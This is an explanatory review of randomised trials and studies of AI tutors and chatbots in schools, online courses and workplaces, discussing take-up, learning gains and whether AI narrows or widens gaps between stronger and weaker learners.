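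The trial narrowed the gap between pupils of good and bad tutors. J-PAL's summary has no results by pupils' background, so it doesn't show whether the gap between richer and poorer children narrowed too. The trial's effect would narrow that gap only where poorer learners get the weaker tutors. Still, all of the pupils were behind and most children in the district were poor, so any gain went largely to a disadvantaged group. The programme is more like the targeted rows of the earlier invented example than a tool that anybody can open. The gain appeared only in tests taken straight after a lesson, and the researchers did not set out to measure the effect on state exams.

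The AI cost only about $20 a year per tutor, but the school district still had to pay the tutors. FEV Tutor, the company that employed them, had closed by January 2025. A college or training provider could use this kind of AI to improve the teaching of inexperienced staff without asking adult learners to do anything new, which would suit those who are uneasy with computers. However, the pupils in the trial were aged 8 to 12 and were tutored during the school day, so the results may not apply to adult evening classes.

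### A tutor that gives hints and a chatbot that gives answers

Pupils who all use an AI tool for the same number of minutes in a timetabled session may still learn less than they would have without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in a trial with 839 pupils in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. One group practised with ordinary GPT-4, which would solve problems on request. A second group used a version that, according to Contractor and Reyes (2026) in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The third group practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

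Pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 did worse in the exam than pupils who had never had it, but those who had used the hint-giving version did not. De Simone and colleagues, who designed the prompts for their Nigerian trial with this danger in mind, summarise the Turkish result as the difference between using a chatbot as a crutch and using it as a tutor. The Turkish programme had only four sessions, so it shows how quickly the effect can appear but not how it develops over a year.

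Copying an answer from a chatbot does little harm to a pupil who already understands the method, but a pupil who doesn't misses practice that might have taught it. The laboratory experiment in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* is consistent with this, since better-prepared students were more likely to question the AI's answers. If that holds in classrooms, an unrestricted chatbot would widen gaps even when all pupils have the same timetabled time with it.

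An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let some of them use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test without AI right afterwards, and were still 0.21 SD ahead a week later. Most of the students who used AI asked it mainly to explain things. The gain faded among the few who mostly had it write the essay. These were students at a selective college who knew a test was coming and whose payment depended on how they did, so they had good reason to learn the material.

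In the trials in Turkey and Nigeria, researchers or teachers chose the version of the chatbot and the instructions it followed. A warehouse worker who uses a free chatbot at home to study for a bookkeeping certificate makes those choices alone and will take the exam without the chatbot.

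## Trials in which learners chose whether to use the AI

Even when a school sets aside time for practice software, pupils usually decide whether to ask its AI tutor for help. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low recorded how pupils made that choice over two school years in the Khanmigo trial, *One Click Away*. Their results probably apply to much workplace training too, since an employer can schedule study time but can hardly make anyone ask a question.

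### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Hamilton County, Tennessee, gives pupils aged about 11 to 14 who are behind in mathematics daily lessons of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of roughly four to eight. At 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these lessons on Khan Academy, which chose exercises to match each pupil's latest test scores. Pupils who got stuck could click an icon to chat with its chatbot, Khanmigo, or pick a suggested question, and Khanmigo would reply with hints and questions but not the answer. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which at 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a chatbot.

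Pupils in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, and over a school year their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 SD more than those of the other grades. The effect was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised for nearly twice as many hours. Both groups attended the same share of their sessions, so unlike the pupils in Nigeria, they did not get extra teaching time. The estimate for both years together narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so chance could account for some of the gain. The researchers measured the gain with the same test whose scores Khan Academy uses to choose exercises, so results from Tennessee's state exam, which are not yet available, will be a useful check.

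Only pupils who were behind took part, so even a small gain narrows the gap between them and the average for their grade. They started about 0.67 SD below that average, so a gain of 0.06 SD closes roughly a tenth of the gap, at a cost of about $15 per pupil per year.

Khan describes his preferred figure, 0.14 SD, as the gain among pupils who stayed in the remedial groups for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing the second-year effect by the share of the time that pupils spent in the groups, about 61%. This assumes that pupils stop benefiting once they leave, so 0.14 SD is too high if they keep some of the benefit. The researchers did not single out the pupils who stayed. Pupils leave the groups when their scores improve, so those who remain in the Khan Academy grades are partly those the software helped least.

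### How pupils used the tutor

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to their exercise records. Of these pupils, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The table shows what the messages contained.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
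|---|---|
| A short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject, such as a request for a joke or a rap | 9.3% |

About 14.5% of the roughly 94,500 messages pupils sent during exercises contained a question or some reasoning. That comes to around 24 per pupil over the year, or about one for every two days of practice. The typical pupil probably sent fewer, because a minority used the tutor much more than the rest. The short answers are harder to interpret because Khanmigo asks questions, so a pupil who types "48" may be avoiding thought or doing what the tutor asked.

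The gain in scores therefore probably came mostly from the practice, but the trial could not test this directly because it had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In Tennessee, each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD, though the true figure could be anything from about zero to 0.015 SD. In an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor, the figure was 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The tutor may therefore have added nothing, or it may have doubled what pupils learned in an hour. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reported that the Tennessee study "found no extra benefits from AI", which is a little too strong because the conclusion rests on this imprecise comparison. Records showing that pupils seldom wrote to the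 tutor are better evidence that it added little.

Estimated differences by background were small. Pupils who qualified for free or cheaper school meals gained 0.005 SD more per term than other pupils, compared with an average effect of 0.04 SD. Estimates for Black pupils, Hispanic pupils and pupils in special education were also within 0.01 SD of those for their classmates, and girls gained about 0.02 SD more than boys. None of these differences is statistically significant, but Oreopoulos and Low note that they can rule out only differences larger than about 0.05 SD, which is more than the average effect. If the average gain was 0.04 SD, poorer pupils could have gained half as much as the others, or about five times as much.

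This result is much more precise in absolute terms than the Medly trial's in England, and it means that Khan Academy with Khanmigo neither widened nor narrowed the gap between richer and poorer pupils by much. It doesn't show what would happen if pupils used the tutor often, and it compares only pupils who were already behind, two thirds of whom were eligible for free or cheaper meals.

### The 5 percent problem

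Software companies often publish much larger effects than 0.06 SD. In 2022, Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD among pupils who used its mathematics software for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week. NWEA, which makes the tests, announced the result in *Students Who Use Math Tool for 30 Minutes per Week*, giving the sample as more than 180,000 pupils. But only 4.7% of the pupils in the study had used the software that much, as the education adviser Laurence Holt pointed out in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. He found the same pattern in studies of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, which reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for pupils who followed the recommendations.

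If only those 4.7% of pupils gained, the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.01 SD (0.26 × 0.047). The 0.26 is also a doubtful estimate of the software's effect on heavy users, because pupils who practise more may differ from the rest and might have done equally well with paper exercises. In Washington, DC, the pupils who used a program called Zearn most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas, although the Khan Academy study found no such pattern.

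Taryn Eames and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), the earlier study with which Oreopoulos and Low compared their results. Using three years of data on more than 200,000 pupils in districts that licensed Khan Academy, they compared years when a teacher's classes practised more with years when they practised less, rather than comparing keen pupils with the rest. As Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, they also measured each pupil's practice by the average time that classmates spent, not the pupil's own time. A pupil's own motivation therefore has little influence on the estimate.

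A class that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD more than it would have with no practice. Eames and colleagues project a gain of 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week, about a third of the 0.26 SD found for heavy users. The rest of the heavy users' gain probably reflects who they were. This was not a randomised trial, and a teacher who starts using the software may change other things in the same year. However, the researchers found no link between mathematics practice and reading scores, and we would expect one if the teaching had improved in general. Yamkovenko and one other co-author work for Khan Academy, and a third, Emma Brunskill, sits on its research advisory board.

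Stronger pupils gained the most, partly because they practised longer and moved through more skills. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the study also found that weaker pupils gained less from each hour. In the gap formula, the stronger group therefore has both more use and a larger effect per hour. Brunskill said in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that pupils benefited more equally when the researchers counted skills mastered instead of hours. So weaker pupils seem to gain about as much as stronger pupils from each skill they master, but they master fewer skills in an hour.

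An AI tutor ought to help pupils who are stuck, since a pupil could get past an exercise in five minutes instead of twenty if someone explained the step they had missed. Every pupil in the Tennessee trial could get that explanation from Khanmigo, but the typical pupil did not ask for it in most sessions in which they made a mistake.

Supervision seems to matter more than the choice of software. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026), supervised sessions in Indian schools raised use of Khan Academy from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, and pupils at all levels of achievement gained. That much extra practice would have added only about 0.1 SD at the average return estimated by Eames and colleagues. The supervision itself, or weaker ordinary lessons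 to begin with, may explain the rest.

### Children who rarely opened a reading tutor

Students may not use a tool even when their school schedules time for it. Carly Robinson, who led the study of free tutoring at the Aspire schools, ran two trials of an AI reading platform with three colleagues (*Access is Not Enough*). The children were in grades 1 to 5, and more than 80% came from poor families. Schools expected all of them to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some children, chosen at random, worked alone. The others worked in small groups with a human tutor, whose job was to encourage them and fix technical problems but not to teach reading. The tutors were after-school programme staff in one district and middle school pupils who were good at English in the other.

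| | After-school district | In-school district |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Ever used the platform without a human tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Minutes a week without a human tutor | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a human tutor | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Extra minutes over the whole trial | about 22 | about 98 |
| Effect of the human tutor on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

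The human tutors led children to read 71% to 80% more stories, even though a ten-minute chat at the start of each session left only about 15 minutes for the platform. But total use was still far below the 30 minutes a week that the platform's maker recommends, and reading scores did not improve. (Neither of the negative effects in the table is statistically significant.) The tutors didn't make children more likely to try the platform.

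The children who used the platform when working alone were more likely to be good readers already and less likely to be in special education. This resembles the 5 percent problem, but it may have little to do with the children's choices. Children in the in-school district spent almost 26 minutes on the platform in weeks when they used it, but their average was low because in most weeks they did not use it at all. A seven-year-old is unlikely to decide to skip an activity for weeks on end, so the adults in charge were probably not running the sessions. Children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week at one of the district's two schools and 3 minutes at the other. That difference is much larger than the effect of the human tutors, although the group at the first school was tiny.

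For adults, the equivalent would be an employer promising staff two half-hour sessions a week with an AI tutor, with some managers cancelling them whenever the shop is busy. Workers with a sympathetic manager would get the training and the others would not.

### Khan Academy's redesign

Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, told Education Week (2025) that getting pupils to engage with Khanmigo was the biggest challenge, as it had been with earlier educational technology. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, only around 15% of pupils with access engage with the tutor. This is consistent with the 96% in Tennessee, where pupils had a daily session and a single message in the whole year was enough to count.

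Khan thinks the first version of Khanmigo was too demanding because pupils had to recognise that they needed help and know how to ask for it. The new version guides pupils through an assignment, offers help without waiting for a question, and prompts them to explain how they got an answer. It works differently for pupils learning a skill than for those reviewing it. Pupils can still ignore it. Khan Academy tried the changes in some districts first and planned to give them to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026. Google has added visual aids and practice materials built with its Gemini model for the new school year (Carter (2026), in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*).

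The redesign's first full school year is still under way, so its effect on test scores is unknown. Khan Academy has published results from about 20 smaller product tests run between October 2025 and April 2026. Each test compared a new version of Khanmigo with the existing one and checked whether pupils got the next problem right without help. The two changes that helped were giving Khanmigo a summary of the problems a pupil had recently got right and wrong, which raised success on the next problem by 3.4%, and offering a short review of an earlier skill the pupil had not mastered, which raised it by 2.7%. Adding examples of other problem types made no difference.

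These gains are small but believable, because the tests covered hundreds of thousands of conversations. They show that Khanmigo has become somewhat better at helping pupils who talk to it. But the tests measured success on a problem a few minutes later, and the gains may not last until an exam. The tests also provide little evidence about pupils who never start a conversation.

Khan also cites rising mathematics scores in Newark, New Jersey. An analysis on Khan Academy's list of its studies links those gains to more hours of practice and more skills mastered, so it is evidence for the practice software, not the AI tutor.

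### Adults who could ignore the chatbot

The experiment by Nie and colleagues on Code in Place, Stanford's free, voluntary online programming course, is the largest test of giving adults an optional chatbot. Participants' average age was 31. Offering them GPT-4, which few used, cut exam participation by 4.3 percentage points and completion of the week's homework by 4.6 points. Both declines remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests the researchers ran.

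The drop in exam participation can't have come only from learners who used the chatbot. If GPT-4 had affected only the 14.2% who used it, their participation would have had to fall by about 30 points (4.3 ÷ 0.142) to lower the average by 4.3 points. Since 62% of them took the exam, 93% would have taken it without the chatbot, which isn't plausible for an optional four-hour exam that fewer than half of the other learners took. The announcement itself must have put some people off. Learners received an email and an introduction explaining that GPT-4 could make programming easier but also made mistakes and might harm their learning.

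The fall was largest, at 7.5 points, among people with a little programming experience. It seemed to be concentrated among those aged 23 to 40, many of whom take the course to improve their job prospects. Some of them may have concluded that programming was no longer worth learning. This is only a guess, but if it is right, advertising an AI tool could discourage people from reskilling for the jobs that AI seems most able to do.

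Among the 180 learners from the poorest countries, the higher exam participation in the group offered GPT-4 amounts to about 16 people. A difference this large would arise by chance 4.5% of the time in a single test, but correcting for 15 tests raises that to 68%, so the result justifies little more than a larger trial in poorer countries.

Among people who had signed up, those who used the chatbot were not obviously more privileged than those who did not. The two groups had almost the same programming experience, and users came from slightly less developed countries on average. Women made up 49% of users and 55% of non-users.

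The 14.2% figure is out of date. In a survey after the course, about 2% of learners said they had used ChatGPT elsewhere, whereas most of Lepp's respondents in Estonia had used AI tools by 2025–26. Most learners now use their own chatbot, so a course that offers one adds less than it did.

Newer studies of university students still find that optional tools go unused. In the trial reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), professors built AI tools for their own courses, and 13 of the 25 who described their experiences afterwards reported uneven or disappointing use. One had made the tools optional and found that students ignored them unless they earned bonus points or the course required them. Another said students used their own AI tools, which were already good enough, for the weekly assignments, but used the professor's practice-exam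 tool extensively.

In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), physics students rated an interactive AI version of a worked example favourably after using it in an assigned session. But when they later chose help for a homework problem, most picked the ordinary worked example and few picked the AI version.

Take-up can be high when learners have a clear task and a deadline. In the timed essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, allowing AI raised the share of students who used it by about 61 percentage points. Students who already used AI often for their studies were the most likely to use it, and their grades made no difference. Habit may therefore matter more than ability among students at a selective college. Among adults as a whole, that habit is unevenly spread, with graduates using chatbots much more than other people.

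### Did learners not want help, or did the tools ask too much?

Oreopoulos and Low lean towards the view that pupils did not want the help. They attribute the low use to reluctance to ask, reliance on routine, and present bias, which is the tendency to weigh effort now more heavily than a later benefit. Some evidence supports this. Nearly all of the pupils had tried Khanmigo, so they knew it was there. One asked it to just give the answer because the question was already marked wrong. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the tutor so that it opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. The share of sessions with a message did not detectably change, so having to click to open the tutor had not been much of an obstacle.

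But besides clicking, a pupil who wants help has to notice that they are confused, work out what is confusing them and put it into words. The tutor then replies with a question such as "What do you notice about the points on the number line?", which is hard to answer if they notice nothing. DiCerbo and her colleagues have seen that many pupils either will not ask the tutor for help or do not know how, according to an article carried by WSB-TV, an American television station. The January change removed only the click, so it is weak evidence against the claim that Khanmigo required too much of pupils. That claim also fits the LearnLM trial, in which the platform started the conversation after a wrong answer and pupils did well.

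Practice software that predates chatbots had the same problem. Holt describes a pupil whose program asked her to "isolate the variable" using "the principles of equivalency and inverse operations". She clicked each possible answer in turn and told an observer that she did not really know what the question meant. In another classroom, pupils avoided the explanatory videos because they lost points for watching them. Neither behaviour looks like a lack of interest in learning, but either could easily be mistaken for it in a usage log.

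Requiring pupils to use the tutor may not be enough. In a smaller experiment with one class in the same district, Oreopoulos and three colleagues varied whether pupils had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. Help from the AI made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The redesigned Khanmigo should help settle the question. If the old version was too demanding, pupils should write to the new one more often and in more depth, and the weakest pupils should gain the most. If they did not want help, they will probably type just enough to dismiss the prompts.

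Neither explanation accounts well for the physics students, who could use the AI tool, had liked it, and still chose something quicker. They seem to have weighed the effort against what the homework required. The students who ignored optional tools but used the practice-exam tool heavily may have done the same. An adult with a forklift licence test next month may well put up with a tutor that keeps asking questions, while someone on a compulsory course that leads to nothing will click through it. If so, whether adults use AI tutors will depend largely on whether their jobs reward what they learn, which also best predicts who takes ordinary courses.

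## Experiments with adults learning and working with AI

Adults who do use AI may not benefit equally. In most workplace experiments, AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, which would narrow gaps without anyone retraining. Experiments on learning hint that AI could widen gaps, because well-prepared people seem to make better use of a chatbot when studying. But many participants in the learning experiments are university students, who are used to studying and sitting exams, so the results may not hold for a warehouse worker who left school at sixteen.

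### Students who questioned the AI and students who copied it

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* reports an experiment in which Jingwei Yi and colleagues gave 318 students from Chinese universities a short course in either Python programming or game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. Students studied the material for 40 minutes, did a 20-minute assignment, reviewed it and sat a 20-minute exam. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at every stage except the exam. The rest had no AI.

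Yi and colleagues then read the chat logs from the assignment and sorted the students by what they mostly did with the AI. Some never used it, some copied its answers without trying the problem themselves, and others tried the problem before asking for help, questioned the AI's answers, or corrected its mistakes. Students in these last three groups generally did better in the exam than students who had no AI, while those who copied or never used it did not. In Python, 28 of the 54 students with AI mostly copied and 5 never used it. In game theory, 47 of 158 mostly copied and 33 never used it.

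Students from higher-ranked universities and those who did better on a short quiz of prior knowledge before the course were more likely to try, question or correct. In game theory, the chance of doing so rose by 17 percentage points with each step up in university rank (low, middle or high) and by 16 points with each step up in prior knowledge. So even with equal access to AI, students may well get unequal results.

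But better-prepared students usually do better in exams without AI too, so we need to compare their lead with AI to their lead without it. The table shows each lead as the number of extra exam points students scored for each step up in rank or prior knowledge. Yi and colleagues published the lead among students with AI and the difference between the two leads. Subtracting one from the other gives the lead among students without AI.

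| Course and measure of background | Lead per step without AI | Lead per step with AI | Share of the lead with AI that behaviour accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory, university rank | 1.6 points | 1.8 points | 14% |
| Game theory, prior knowledge | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 19% |
| Python, university rank | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 31% |
| Python, prior knowledge | 1.7 points | 2.8 points | 32% |

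In game theory, the lead of students from higher-ranked universities was nearly as large without AI as with it. In Python, their lead was about twice as large with AI, which would be a serious widening if it were reliable. But only 81 students took Python, and none of the four differences between the leads is statistically significant. Yi and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

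The last column also supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Among students who had AI, behaviour accounts for 14% to 32% of the lead, so more than two thirds of it remains when we compare students who behaved alike.

Even that share may not be an effect of behaviour, because the researchers randomised which students got the AI but not how they used it. Students who try a problem before asking may simply be more motivated. They may also already understand enough to make an attempt, in which case telling a struggling classmate to "try first" would do little. A trial could settle this by teaching a random half of the students to attempt and check, then comparing the two halves' exam results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, raises a similar problem with trials that compare different versions of an AI tool. They show which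 version works better, but not that it works by changing how people think.

Whether people copy an AI's answers probably depends on their circumstances as well as their character. In game theory, about a third of the students took an answer straight from the AI on the first problem, and more than 80% did on the last. They had only 20 minutes and could earn more by finishing early. Adults who study after a shift are also short of time and may copy for the same reason. They may not notice that they are learning little. In Python, where the AI's answers were almost always right, willingness to study with AI rose most clearly among students who had mostly copied its answers or ignored it.

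### Skill at using AI

Using AI well might be a skill that people can learn separately from the subject they are studying. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) call this skill "AI interaction competence", the ability to ask a chatbot precise questions and to check and refine its answers. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how large language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, videos and classmates.

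The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group scored 48%. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not gain detectably more from ChatGPT, but students with more interaction competence did. Among beginners, those with high interaction competence gained the most and those with low interaction competence gained much less.

This would be fairly good news for people with little schooling, since a few habits of questioning and checking are probably easier to teach than several years of missed education. But the study is a weak basis for that hope. Anand and Idan list interaction competence among students' self-ratings, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour. If it was a self-rating, it may partly measure confidence. The exam was also about language models, so students who were good at using them may have already known more about the subject.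 And 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, but only 9 dropped out of the group with it, so the groups who sat the exam were no longer strictly comparable.

The results on grades and prior knowledge also do not show that background is irrelevant, because engineering students at one university differ much less from each other than adults in general do. Anand and Idan noticed that the students who knew least at the start seemed to get no clear extra benefit from ChatGPT, perhaps because they did not know what to ask.

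The paper recommends training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes in using AI, which the experiment did not test. It tested a simpler kind of help by giving some beginners in the ChatGPT group a list of the essential topics in a sensible order. They scored 45%, versus 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and the list seemed to help most where interaction competence was low. Both results are only weakly significant, so a larger trial might not confirm them. Requiring beginners to study four hours a day instead of three made no difference, and they scored 37%.

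### A tutor that chooses the next problem

Software can also make the decisions that weaker learners find hard. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor that picks each learner's next exercise. The learners were pupils at ten Taipei high schools who took a five-month Python course, but the trial is relevant here because many adults now have to learn the same subject from scratch.

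All the pupils had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a pupil had made a real effort. A randomly chosen half worked through a fixed series of exercises, from easy to hard. For the other half, software used each pupil's attempts, code changes and chatbot conversations to estimate how well they had mastered the topic and how fast they were learning. It then chose one of four difficulty levels for the next exercise, planning several exercises ahead and updating its estimates after each one.

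On a written exam with no devices, pupils who had the personalised sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. The table shows the gains by pupils' previous experience and by how selective their school was.

| Pupils | Gain from the personalised sequence |
|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 SD |
| Pupils with intermediate or proficient coding skills | 0.008 SD |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 SD |
| More selective schools | 0.039 SD |

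Chung and colleagues conclude that the software may help to close gaps, and this is the most encouraging pattern in any of the learning trials. However, the published significance levels imply a standard error of about 0.14 SD for the 0.21 SD difference between beginners and experienced coders, and about 0.15 SD for the difference between school types, so chance could account for either. The analysis also covers only 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part, because it excludes dropouts and some others.

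The personalised group completed no more exercises than the other pupils, but spent longer on them and made more attempts. They also asked the chatbot for explanations more often and for answers less often. Because the researchers randomised the sequence, this is better evidence about behaviour than the Chinese students' chat logs. How people use an AI tutor seems to depend partly on whether they are working on something they can nearly do.

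Adults would need a reason to stay in a course for five months. The Taipei pupils had lectures, homework and a government-endorsed certificate that counted towards college applications. The software might make an evening course for adults work better for beginners, but it has not been shown to get them to enrol.

A smaller experiment, *AI Cosmos* (2026), also found larger immediate gains from a structured learning system, built from AI agents, than from a plain AI assistant, by 0.56 SD. The advantage appeared at both low and high levels of prior knowledge and AI literacy, but with only 15 to 22 people per arm in each subgroup, the experiment could not show who benefits most. Compared with an AI set up to act as a teacher, the system's overall advantage was 0.34 SD, which is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

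### AI that lets less educated people do the work

Some economists think AI could narrow gaps without people having to learn new skills, by letting those with little formal training do work that used to require much more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, tests this idea most directly, because it compares people with different levels of education on the same task.

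In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, read an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report with a figure and a table, then write a reply explaining what had gone wrong and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered a few questions about the same case without the chatbot. Participants counted as less educated if they had finished high school but completed less than half of any later degree, and as more educated if they had completed more than half of one.

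The table gives average scores in SDs, with the less educated group without AI set to zero on each test.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Questions afterwards, people who had worked without AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Questions afterwards, people who had worked with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

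In one experiment, AI closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business task. Without AI, 50% of the less educated and 65% of the more educated found the cause of a business's problem. With it, 84% and 88% did. Less educated people with AI also wrote much better replies than more educated people without it.

The chat logs show modest differences in how the two groups used the chatbot, which help explain the small remaining gap of 0.139 SD, though that gap is not statistically significant. Both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with a similar share of the task. The more educated participants gave somewhat more detailed instructions, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the chatbot's text into their reply unchanged.

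Participants needed a personal computer and a high school diploma, so the experiment excluded many of the people who are least likely to take up training. The task was also the kind AI does well, since the report contained everything needed to solve it.

The trial also gave everyone in the AI group the chatbot and a short tutorial, and more than 80% of each education group used it. Access to AI raised the scores of less educated participants about 1.5 times as much as those of more educated participants (1.242 ÷ 0.834). By the gap formula, AI narrows the gap on this task only if more educated people are less than 1.5 times as likely to use it. In the New York Fed's survey, American graduates were 2.6 times as likely as other workers to use AI at work.

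At those rates of use, 59% and 23%, the gap would be about 0.75 SD, wider than the 0.55 SD gap without AI. This is only an illustration, because it combines American rates of use with Argentine results and treats the effect of access as the effect of use. But Cruces and colleagues also expect unequal adoption to weaken or reverse the narrowing they found.

### Customer-support agents

Evidence from a workplace points the same way as the Argentine task. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who provided customer support by text chat for a business software company. The company gradually introduced an AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that read each chat and suggested replies. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they followed 38% of them on average.

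Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service agents solved 15% more problems an hour with an AI tool. The gain was 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents and about zero among the most skilled fifth, whose customers became slightly less satisfied. New agents with the tool were as productive after two months as agents without it were after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI passed on the habits of the best agents to everyone else, which would also explain why the best agents gained so little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, likewise found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

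Cruces and colleagues cite a similar result for management consultants, among whom AI improved the work of weaker performers by about 43% and of stronger ones by 17%. But the consultants all worked for one firm, and the support agents all did the same job. Experiments like these show that AI can narrow gaps among people an employer has already hired, but they provide little evidence about people who could not get the job.

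### Business owners in Kenya

AI does not always help weaker performers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners, some of whom were randomly chosen to get access to an AI assistant that gave business advice. The assistant ran on GPT-4, a more capable model than the one the support agents used.

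The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they acted on.

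The nature of the work probably explains much of the contrast with customer support. A support agent gets a suggested reply to one customer's problem and soon sees whether it worked. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get several plausible ideas and wait months to find out whether the chosen one worked. Both groups of owners got ideas from AI, but they had to judge for themselves which ones suited their businesses.

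The Kenyan result does not contradict the Argentine one, because education and business performance are different things. But it is relevant to how people might use AI to plan a career change. A worker who asks a chatbot which course to take or which occupation to aim for is in much the same position as the Kenyan owners. She will get sensible-sounding options, and the hard part is choosing among them.

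### What people can do once the AI is gone

In the Argentine experiment, a sizeable gap between more and less educated participants returned when the chatbot was gone. On the questions afterwards, the more educated scored 0.200 SD higher among people who had worked with AI and 0.300 SD higher among those who had worked without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not. That is about a seventh of their 1.242 SD gain on the task itself, although the comparison is rough because the tests differed.

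Even that seventh may be memory more than skill. The questions came straight afterwards and covered the same case, so anyone the chatbot had told the cause of the problem could repeat it. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the gain learning for this reason. A new case a month later would be a better test of skill.

Time spent on the task made a large difference to how much people retained. Among those who asked the chatbot for a lot of help, people who spent more time than average on the task wrote replies as good as those of people who spent less. On the questions afterwards, those who spent more time scored 0.73 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for the others. People chose how long to spend, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups, but it remained after adjusting for education, age and work experience.

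Skilled workers can also lose out when they have to learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (ready-made code that other programs can use) that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

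Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that programmers who had AI scored 50% on average, while those without it scored 67%. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Some spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they lost the time it saved. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

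Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every participant's screen and found six ways of working with the AI, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%. In the three highest-scoring patterns, people asked the AI for explanations or asked only about concepts, and worked out the rest themselves. In the three lowest-scoring patterns, they had the AI write or debug the code. With 26 people in the AI group, each pattern covers only about four people, and again nobody was randomly assigned to a way of working. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand over the work, as many real jobs do.

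Differences between the tasks can help explain the apparent conflict between the results for the Argentine adults and the programmers. The Argentine adults only had to remember a case, which took no new skill. The programmers had to learn how a tool worked, and those without AI seem to have learned by running into errors and fixing them. The programmers' task is closer to reskilling.

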